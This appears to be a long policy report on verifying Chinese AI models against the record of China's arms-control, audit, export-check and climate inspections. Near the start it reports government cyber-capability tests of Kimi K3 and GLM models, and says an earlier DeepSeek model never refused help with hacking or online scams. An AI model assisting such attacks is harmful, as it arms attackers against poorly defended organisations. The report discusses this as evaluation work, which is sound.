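Fitting this to many models and tasks at once gives each model a single score. By that score, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own report had implied a lag of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of benchmarks, since the model did much worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that it could not have trained on. This small example shows why a verifier would not accept tests that a developer chose itself.

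A Chinese reader might make the same objection to CAISI, which belongs to the government of China's main competitor. CAISI partly answers this by saying it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Anyone with enough computing power can also repeat the public part of the test, because the weights are openly available.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of tests that the British AI Security Institute and CAISI ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and measured how far a model could get towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an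 average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

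Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had to switch off the closed American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. When CAISI asked an earlier DeepSeek model to assist with hacking or online scams, the model never refused, according to Just Security. Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025.

Testing has also shown some effects of China's political rules. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Developers put most of their effort into the risks their own regulator checks, and the weak safeguards against hacking fit this pattern. If that is why the safeguards are weak, Chinese companies would probably improve them quickly once the CAC tested for them.

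A tester can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than an ordinary customer can examine a closed one. The tester can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and study its internal calculations, and the developer cannot see the tester's questions. But the weights do not show what data the company used, how many chips it needed, which tests it ran before release, what it did about the results or what else happened inside the company during development.

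Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has a stronger model that it has not released. By testing without the developer's consent, they could show that a released model breaks an agreed safety limit, but not that the developer complies with a rule about unreleased models or the size of training runs.

The Just Security article recommends more testing of Chinese models alongside "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". Advice like this feeds Beijing's suspicion of American motives, and that suspicion could extend to an audit.

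### How export limits could end outside testing

Outsiders depend on Chinese companies choosing to publish weights and on Beijing allowing it. In the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that one idea was to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models while still letting them use those models online.

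On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries followed with a formal draft that would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others, and called it routine management aimed at no particular country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. They include top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents and large computing clusters (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

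The draft export controls have had a mild effect so far. Developers have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the account tied to state television, announced the registrations and said companies could continue business as usual. Z.ai also publicly released the weights of GLM-5.3 that month. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 2 November.

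However, registration gives the government a chance to object before a model leaves the country. If it began to refuse, foreigners would have only online access. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that the draft does not restrict such access. The test of Kimi K3 suggests how relying on it could limit outside testing. The two institutes published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their usual tests, so their estimate of its hacking ability was less certain than for other models.

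A company that controls access can also see a tester's questions, limit how many they can ask, or close their account. It could give a known evaluator a safer version of the model. Foreign governments would need the developer's cooperation for tests they can now run without asking. They would therefore have more reason to negotiate for access.

The controls could complicate that negotiation too. Giving an unreleased model to evaluators abroad might count as an export and need a licence. Chinese negotiators could avoid the problem by offering tests inside China, on Chinese machines, with foreign experts present or with test questions that both sides had agreed on. That would keep the weights in the country, but the foreign experts would need a way to confirm that the model being tested was the one the company actually used.

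## China's record with arms control inspectors

Foreign inspectors have worked inside China for more than three decades, mostly at chemical plants and civilian nuclear sites. In that time, China has kept them away from its weapons complex and refused to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear arsenals. These decisions are some of the best evidence of how Beijing might treat AI inspectors, because each time it had to weigh what outsiders would learn against what it would gain.

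### Nuclear sites that China chooses

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks called "safeguards", which consist of measurements, records and inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept them, but exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All five have nevertheless opened some civilian sites to the IAEA.

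China was the last of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to offer to open some of its nuclear plants to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its announcement in September 1985 surprised delegates at the agency's annual conference and followed the first inspection of such a site in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China also had a commercial reason to make the offer, since foreign suppliers often wanted inspections in return for their technology. Two months earlier, President Reagan had sent Congress an agreement on nuclear trade with China. The resulting safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989), lets China use IAEA inspections to meet the terms of other deals.

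China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA leaves China with much of the control. The IAEA chooses which sites to inspect, but only from a list that China writes and can shorten. China can also remove material from safeguards by notifying the agency. It can reject any inspector, although the IAEA's Board considers the matter if repeated rejections impede inspections. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs, and it must protect trade secrets. If China considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors study the documents in China and leave them there. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to a model's weights.

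Inspectors rely mainly on bookkeeping. For each area of a plant, they compare the material that should be there with the amount they measure:

M = (B + R − S) − E

B is the stock at the start of the period, R is what the area received, S is what it shipped out and E is the measured stock at the end. If a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 1,050 kg left. If inspectors find 1,046 kg, M is 4 kg, and they have to judge whether measurement errors could explain the gap. They can do this without learning much about how the plant works.

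By 2004 China had put nine facilities on its list. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports 30, including reactors, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line. The ministry also says that China and the IAEA worked out together how to safeguard a new type of gas-cooled reactor. This is a small precedent for the joint design of AI checks that Dong wants.

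The IAEA uses little of this access. In 2024 it had one Chinese power reactor and one enrichment plant under safeguards, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's regular survey of nuclear disarmament (2026). The agency has little reason to spend money checking whether a country that already has nuclear weapons is diverting civilian material to make more, and it had only one site under safeguards in the United States, so the low number in China is not necessarily China's doing.

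In 2002 China became the first nuclear-armed state to bring an Additional Protocol into force. These protocols normally give the IAEA more information and wider access, but China's, like Russia's, omits "complementary access", the inspectors' right to visit places beyond those they usually check. The American protocol includes it, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021), a Washington nonprofit, notes that the United States excludes activities of direct national security significance and decides when and where to restrict what inspectors see. Both governments kept inspectors out of their weapons work, but China gave them less access elsewhere.

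China seems to have kept to this limited agreement. For 2024, the IAEA found no sign that any of the five nuclear powers had secretly withdrawn material from safeguards. The finding covers only the selected sites, so it isn't evidence about plutonium or uranium elsewhere in China.

China has a worse record on voluntary reporting. In 1997 nine countries, including all five nuclear powers, agreed to tell the IAEA each year how much civilian plutonium they held. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) shows that China last reported for the end of 2016, when it had 40.9 kg. By March 2026 it had filed nothing for 2017 through 2024. The other eight countries all reported for 2024, though the United States had skipped its report for 2023.

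China stopped reporting at about the time it began building a new fast reactor, a type that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. The reporting was voluntary, so stopping broke no treaty. A voluntary promise to report on AI could lapse in the same way, just when the information became most useful to a rival.

### Seven hundred chemical inspections

China accepted far more oversight under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997 and applies the same rules to every member's chemical industry. Each government declares the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then inspects some of them.

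China declared 1,425 industrial facilities in March 2015, according to the Chinese report on implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. Only 38 were in the higher-risk category of dual-use chemicals, while 1,211 were in the broad category that includes ordinary organic chemical plants. China had about a quarter of all facilities declared worldwide, according to the report.

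*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) reports that China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial plants. Many of the others concerned chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), China has set up an office in its industry ministry and others in the provinces to handle the visits.

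Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant with higher-risk chemicals gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last four days. Most other plants get five days' notice of an inspection that can last one day. Guidance from India's National Authority for the convention describes the procedure, which is common to all members. The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours on the site, its safety rules and any restrictions on access. The inspectors can then go around the plant, question staff and read records.

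The treaty also protects companies' secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a government can take any measures it thinks necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still demonstrates compliance. It can tell inspectors which equipment, documents or areas are sensitive and irrelevant to their visit. Photographs and plans that inspectors need for only one plant can stay locked up there. The OPCW must give a government 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

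These rules cover routine visits to declared plants. Any member can also request a "challenge" inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The host can then negotiate "managed access", which limits what inspectors see without turning them away. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present, or let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random.

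China worried that other states would abuse the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which one member can request at a site in another. When it signed the treaty in January 1993, it declared that members must not use these inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. Later that year, the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, but the United States refused to apologise. China ratified the treaty anyway. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so it is unknown whether China would allow one at a military base.

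Since then, China has complained about routine inspections as a heavily regulated industry might. In a position paper for the treaty's 2023 review conference, the People's Republic of China (2023) asked for simpler procedures, less discretion for inspectors and fewer repeat visits to plants that handle certain widely used chemicals, such as flame retardants. It also pointed out that during the pandemic it had accepted inspections in consecutive weeks and opened five temporary points of entry. None of its proposals would exempt a whole type of plant.

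China benefited from joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since 2000 the treaty has barred members from trading the higher-risk dual-use chemicals with non-members, so staying out would have hurt Chinese exporters. The treaty also obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China, which Beijing says have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the Second World War.

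Whether China has complied fully is disputed. Beijing says every inspection report has confirmed its compliance, but outsiders cannot read those reports. The US State Department has said it cannot certify China's compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses. Routine visits to commercial plants could not settle that dispute.

### A test ban with sensors but no inspectors

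China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last announced test, but has never ratified it. The United States, whose Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, has not ratified it either. The treaty cannot come into force until both countries and several others ratify it, and no on-site inspections can take place under it before then.

During the negotiations, China tried to make these inspections hard to start and opposed letting states use their own intelligence to justify them. Under the compromise, 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve an inspection. By contrast, a challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

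Other parts of the treaty's verification system already work. A worldwide network of sensors detects vibrations, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles from possible explosions. China agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has built all of them except a station in Beijing, which still has no site. The treaty's organisation has certified that six stations meet its technical standards, most recently one in Kunming in August 2025. Progress was slow, and the first certification came about twenty years after China signed. But China eventually let an international body collect data from its territory without waiting for the United States to ratify.

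American officials have accused China of carrying out small secret nuclear tests. China's foreign ministry says the country has kept its testing moratorium and done nothing contrary to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's monitoring network can miss very small explosions. Inspections might settle the matter, but they are unavailable, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty.

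The test ban also suggests that China will sometimes accept an agreement that preserves another country's lead. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and China 45, so a ban preserved a large American advantage in test data. But China completed a final series of tests before signing. Beijing might likewise be more willing to accept limits on AI once it thinks its own models are good enough.

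### Refusing to count warheads

China has refused to join the United States and Russia in negotiating nuclear limits. New START, the last treaty limiting those two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Two months later the ministry wrote that it was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to take part at this stage, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first.

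The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. China's arsenal is growing quickly, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. A cap in proportion to present arsenals would keep China far behind. Even an equal cap, which would leave China room to grow, might let inspectors learn where it keeps its weapons. A small arsenal depends more on concealment than a large one, as Coe and Vaynman's argument about monitoring would suggest.

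The ministry says openness about nuclear weapons should be voluntary and warns that "inappropriate transparency" can be destabilising. It calls China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure of transparency", but inspectors cannot verify a promise about future conduct.

China supports technical research on verification, but it opposes developing verification measures apart from a particular treaty or using a single template for all treaties. If Beijing took the same view of AI, it might join research into verification tools but resist a permanent inspectorate that had no agreed rule to enforce.

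China has accepted some exchanges of information about nuclear weapons. In 2009 China and Russia agreed to notify each other of missile launches, and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. In September 2024 China warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. These warnings resemble a channel for reporting AI incidents more than an inspection.

### The biological inspectorate that never existed

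The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol to add declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected cheating. The draft allowed each state to take the measures it considered necessary to protect confidential information, and required the head of the proposed organisation to set strict rules for handling it.

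These protections did not satisfy the United States, where drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without doing much to expose cheating. The negotiations collapsed within weeks.

China wanted a binding protocol and has since called for new talks, but during the negotiations it tried to weaken the inspections. Like several developing countries, it resisted routine visits to sites that were not under suspicion and wanted a vote before any investigation could begin. It also sought to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment. With Iran, Pakistan and others, it objected when the chairman offered a compromise in place of the negotiators' text.

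The United States rejected the proposed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention before China had to decide whether to accept it. China's support for the protocol since then has committed it to little, so it is much weaker evidence of willingness to accept inspections than China's record of admitting chemical weapons inspectors. The United States has accused China of failing to account fully for past biological weapons work, which China denies, and there is still no inspectorate to investigate.

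### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

The Soviet Union refused American inspectors for about forty years. In 1955 Nikita Khrushchev dismissed President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual reconnaissance flights as spying. In 1963 the Soviets offered two or three inspections a year under a full ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. Unable to agree, the two governments settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which they found hardest to detect from outside.

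Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, changed this policy in stages. In 1986 Soviet scientists let a private American group install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. That September, 35 states agreed in Stockholm to allow short-notice inspections of large military exercises in Europe, and Moscow gave up its right to refuse them. Under the INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases and kept a permanent watch outside a factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

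A sensor that could recognise a banned missile without exposing the design of a permitted one made this easier. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that it measured neutrons because two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside but had different warheads. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also credit new verification methods with eventually making the treaty possible.

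But scientists had known how to count neutrons for decades, and the larger change was in what Soviet leaders wanted. Gorbachev hoped to reduce the cost of the arms race and to remove from West Germany the American Pershing II missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Coe and Vaynman found that Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would hardly weaken their military. Gorbachev was also loosening censorship at home, so the Soviet Union was already less closed when it admitted inspectors in 1988 than when it had refused them.

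This precedent is only partly encouraging for AI. A closed state reversed its long-standing refusal of inspections within about three years, and smaller inspections prepared the way for larger ones. But the reversal came with a new leader and a wider opening of the country, and Xi's China has shown no sign of either.

### What went with acceptance

| Case | Equal duties | Where inspectors or sensors go | Who inspects | Effect on relative strength | Result |
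|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards in China | No, lighter for nuclear powers | Civilian sites on China's list | International agency | None | Accepted |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Mainly civilian plants | International agency | Little | Accepted |
| Nuclear test ban | Yes | Monitoring stations | International agency | Preserves the American lead in test data | Signed, not ratified |
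| Biological protocol | Yes | Mainly civilian sites | Planned international agency | Little | China never had to decide |
| US-Russian nuclear limits | Depends on the terms | Military sites | The rival states | Could hold China in third place | Refused |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Military sites and factories | The rival state | Soviets gave up more missiles | Accepted by Moscow |

China has admitted inspectors from international agencies, mainly at civilian sites, under agreements that did not weaken it relative to its rivals. It refused inspections in which rivals would have counted its nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention was probably easier for China to accept because it imposes equal duties, but China also accepts unequal rules that favour it, such as those for IAEA safeguards.

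These conditions occurred together so often that it is hard to say which mattered most. For example, no government has offered China large-scale bilateral inspections of civilian sites, so the record cannot show whether China objects more to American inspectors or to inspectors at military sites. The Soviet Union accepted both, which shows that a closed state can do so if it wants the agreement enough.

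An international body that checked every country's frontier developers against the same release test would fit China's past choices fairly well, unlike a treaty that let Americans count the chips in Chinese military data centres.

### Where AI is different

Weapons inspectors usually have something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts from any country can check a radiation reading, but no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Governments also have little reliable knowledge of what another country's computers are doing. Harack and colleagues still see an advantage in chips, which are easier to control physically than data or algorithms. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort.

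Managed access would also work less well in data centres than in chemical inspections. Chemical inspectors can work after the host has logged off its computers, because the evidence is in pipes, tanks and records. In a data centre, the evidence and the secrets are on the same machines, so the host cannot cover the equipment without hiding what the inspectors came to check.

China's distinction between civilian and military sites would also be harder to apply to AI, because one data centre could serve both the public and the army, while a nuclear power can keep its weapons material at separate plants. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Beijing might have to do this before it could list a data centre for inspection as it lists a reactor.

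Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that AI changes too fast for slow negotiations. Nuclear weapons developed over decades, but frontier AI developers release several generations of models in the four years China took to turn its offer of safeguards into an agreement in force. An AI treaty would need a way to update its tests without being ratified again. The chemical treaty suggests this can be awkward, since China complains that its categories no longer fit some chemicals that industry now makes in large quantities.

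Private ownership may matter less than Fujimoto and Benz suggest. They also stress that companies build frontier models, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons, but the chemical treaty already requires governments to open commercial plants. Chinese officials have worked from a conference room in an AI company's office, so Beijing could presumably make its developers admit an inspector. American companies might be harder to persuade, as drug companies were in 2001. AI inspectors would have only a few frontier developers to visit, while China alone has more than a thousand declared chemical facilities.

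Five Chinese cases and one Soviet case are too few to support a firm prediction, and the Chinese cases are not independent of one another. Between 1988 and 1998, when China was poorer and wanted foreign technology and recognition, it agreed to all the inspections it now accepts. It has joined no new arms inspectorate since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, although there has been no major new one to join. Under Xi, it has continued to receive chemical weapons inspectors and has brought more test-ban monitoring stations into the international network. The one practice it dropped, plutonium reporting, was voluntary.

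## China's record with financial, trade, climate and health checks

Foreign governments and international bodies have also asked to see Chinese audit files, factories, emissions data and hospital records. These requests resemble AI audits more closely than weapons inspections do, because most concern companies or scientists. They are more recent, and China made most of the decisions described here under Xi Jinping.

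### A decade of refused audit papers

Any company that sells shares in the United States needs an auditor to check its accounts. An American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors. Its staff choose some of an auditor's finished audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditor checked and found. The PCAOB does this in more than 50 jurisdictions. For years it could not do so in China, although about 200 Chinese companies traded on American exchanges.

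Beijing gave national security as its reason. The audit working papers for a state oil company, for example, might describe its reserves or its dealings with ministries. *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) traces the deadlock to 2012, when American regulators began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms. American law required the firms to hand over papers that Chinese law forbade them to send abroad. Even Hong Kong's regulator did not receive its first audit papers from the mainland until December 2020.

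The two governments signed a memorandum on enforcement in 2013 and agreed on a trial inspection of one mainland firm in 2016, according to Orrick's *The U.S. and China Reach Agreement on Audit Cooperation* (2022). Regular inspections did not follow. China insisted on a cooperative agreement before granting any access, and on reviewing the papers before the Americans saw them, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* recounts. The PCAOB complained that Chinese officials then repeatedly took positions that prevented the two sides from completing or carrying out such an agreement.

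Congress lost patience in 2020, the year Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted inventing about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which provided for a ban on trading in a company's shares if China blocked inspection of its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. The PCAOB made its first formal finding of obstruction in December 2021.

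The threat's weakness was that a forced delisting would also reduce the value of shares that Americans already owned. Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024) argue in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act* that the delisting provisions might well harm the investors they were supposed to protect. Beijing could therefore have gambled that Washington would back down, but it did not take that risk.

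In April 2022 China's securities regulator, the CSRC, proposed looser secrecy rules for companies listed abroad. The Asia Society judged that the change fell short of the full access Washington wanted, and predicted that Beijing might admit inspectors after first pushing companies with sensitive data to leave American exchanges. In July the Financial Times reported a plan to sort companies by whether their data was non-sensitive, sensitive or "secretive" (Cyprus Mail, *China plans three-tier data strategy to avoid U.S. delistings*, 2022). The CSRC denied the report. But on 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they were leaving the New York Stock Exchange. The two governments reached an agreement on inspections two weeks later.

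### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The two sides described the agreement of 26 August 2022 differently. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), published that day, American inspectors alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese officials. They would see complete working papers, keep what they needed and have direct access to the people who had done the audits.

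Yicai Global's *China, US Reach Audit Deal* reports that, in the Chinese account, the two sides would coordinate inspection plans in advance and the Americans would get documents through the Chinese authorities. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that compared the two versions, notes that Chinese officials would also take part in interviews. The CSRC stressed that the terms bound both countries equally, according to China Justice Observer's *China and U.S. Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* (2022). In practice, this reciprocity required little of Washington, because hardly any American companies sell shares in mainland China.

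Both descriptions can be accurate, because a Chinese official can bring a file to an American inspector without removing anything and sit in on an interview without answering the questions. This let Beijing tell its public that it had supervised the foreigners and Washington tell Congress that it had seen everything. *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes the "view only" procedures the two sides agreed on for the most sensitive material. Inspectors read the papers unredacted but handle them under special restrictions.

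The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending 32 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022, according to Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*. The PCAOB said the team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. It inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong.

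The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (15 December 2022) describes how its inspectors looked for resistance. They chose the kinds of audits that China had previously refused to show, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits and added three during the visit, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day, so China could not have prepared only the files it expected them to request. The inspectors read thousands of pages and asked to take away copies of documents twice, midway through the visit and at the end. According to the PCAOB, Chinese officials met the deadlines for both requests and did not withhold or redact anything.

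The PCAOB also wanted testimony for its investigations of suspected wrongdoing. It gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August, and the CSRC arranged for them to appear on the dates the PCAOB had proposed. Chinese officials had been helping with document requests in these cases since April, four months before the agreement.

The PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction in December 2022. *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022) reported that about 200 companies no longer faced removal from American exchanges.

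The inspectors found serious faults. In a report released in 2023, the PCAOB said the auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their conclusions in all four audits it examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC. Inspectors choose audits partly for their risk, so these results don't show how common such failures are in Chinese audits generally. The PCAOB also said it often finds similar rates when it first inspects a country. Still, China had let foreigners find these faults and publish them. The two firms audited 40% of the market by value, and the PCAOB expected its inspections to cover 99% by the end of 2023.

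The departure of the five state companies makes this success less complete. The PCAOB could still inspect audits from their years in New York, but not later ones. Beijing had given the inspectors full access to the audits of companies listed on American exchanges after deciding which companies would stay listed there.

### How the audit agreement stands in 2026

PCAOB inspections have continued for four years. Its reports dated December 2025 include one on Da Hua, a mainland firm, and one on BDO, a Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB has also punished people over its findings, including three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm in 2024.

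American doubts have still grown. In May 2025, 23 state officials asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to consider delisting Chinese companies, calling it "questionable whether these inspections are sufficient" (Utah State Treasurer, *Letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins from 23 State Officials*, 2025). In February 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). Neither the letter nor Atkins's remark includes a specific example of a file that China held back.

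In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the agency. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the chairman of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) adds that the Americans repeated that they would not lower their standards. The first test had taken place entirely in Hong Kong, but American inspectors were now working on the mainland too, while the two countries were quarrelling about much else.

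### Visits to see how buyers use American goods

The United States requires licences for many exports with military uses, and it sends officials abroad to see whether buyers have the goods and use them as promised. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges each of these "end-use checks" in China, and its officials go along.

By 2022 the visits had nearly stopped. American officials complained that the ministry had delayed them for about two years, though pandemic restrictions explain some of the delay. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department announced sweeping limits on chip exports and set two deadlines for checks. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days after a request, the department would start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods slower and riskier. After another 60 days, it would start moving the company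 to the Entity List. Exports to companies on that list require licences, which the department often refuses. The department put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day it set the deadlines.

Visits soon became much more frequent. That December the department took about 25 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List after completing its checks. It moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Moscow had prevented checks there. In August 2023, days before the American commerce secretary visited Beijing, it took another 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List.

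The October rule was probably not the only cause, because some checks took place before the deadlines were announced. The department cleared a subsidiary of the Chinese drug maker WuXi Biologics on the same day it announced the deadlines. That subsidiary had been on the Unverified List since February. Being on the list was already a penalty, so Chinese companies that wanted American goods had a strong reason, both before and after October, to press their ministry to allow the visits.

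Admitting inspectors did not guarantee good treatment. The department put Yangtze Memory Technologies, a chip maker, on the Unverified List in October, then added it to the Entity List in December because it thought the firm might supply blacklisted companies. A Chinese firm considering an AI audit could reasonably ask whether a good result would protect it from sanctions on other grounds.

The commerce ministry still controls access, and there is too little public information since 2023 to tell whether visits now happen on time. Counting the chips in a building during a visit also would not reveal what they had been used to train.

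China has since adopted a similar method. Under export rules in force since December 2024, its commerce ministry can check how foreign buyers use sensitive Chinese goods and put those who do not cooperate on a "watch list". This makes it harder for Beijing to object in principle to such visits, at least when the inspecting country supplied the goods.

### Emissions reports and "non-intrusive" review

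At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the United States wanted outsiders to verify that large developing countries, including China, were keeping their promises on emissions. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, offered to help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020, but only under a deal that required transparency from all the major economies. China replied that it would report on its own efforts, but that foreigners had no right to inspect them because China was paying for them itself. Its vice foreign minister, He Yafei, offered dialogue that was "not intrusive" and did not infringe on sovereignty.

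The Copenhagen Accord was a compromise. Developing countries would measure their own climate actions and report every two years, and other states could then discuss the reports through "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. Only foreign-funded projects would face international verification.

The 2015 Paris Agreement made countries' duties more equal but kept this tone. Under Article 13, countries must run the reporting system in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". Every country must report its emissions, and experts from other countries review the figures. Rules from 2018 forbid reviewers from judging whether a country's target is adequate. Reviewers may visit a country, but a developing country that lacks capacity can choose a review outside the country.

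China has reported more under these rules over time. By the end of 2012, it had published national emissions inventories for only 1994 and 2005. It filed its first report under the Paris system in December 2024, with figures for 2020 and 2021. Reviewers check methods and arithmetic and can ask questions, but they cannot enter a power station to verify its records. That matters because Chinese figures have been badly wrong before. In 2015 the statistics agency raised its estimate of 2012 coal use by about 600 million tonnes, more than Germany burned in two years.

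Outsiders can partly make up for this by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that the atmosphere contained more CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, than countries' reports could explain. They traced much of the excess to eastern China using measurements from South Korea and Japan, without needing permission to enter a factory. The Chinese government at first played down the problem, then cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. AI training leaves no such trace in the air, but American and British institutes do something fairly similar when they test published Chinese models.

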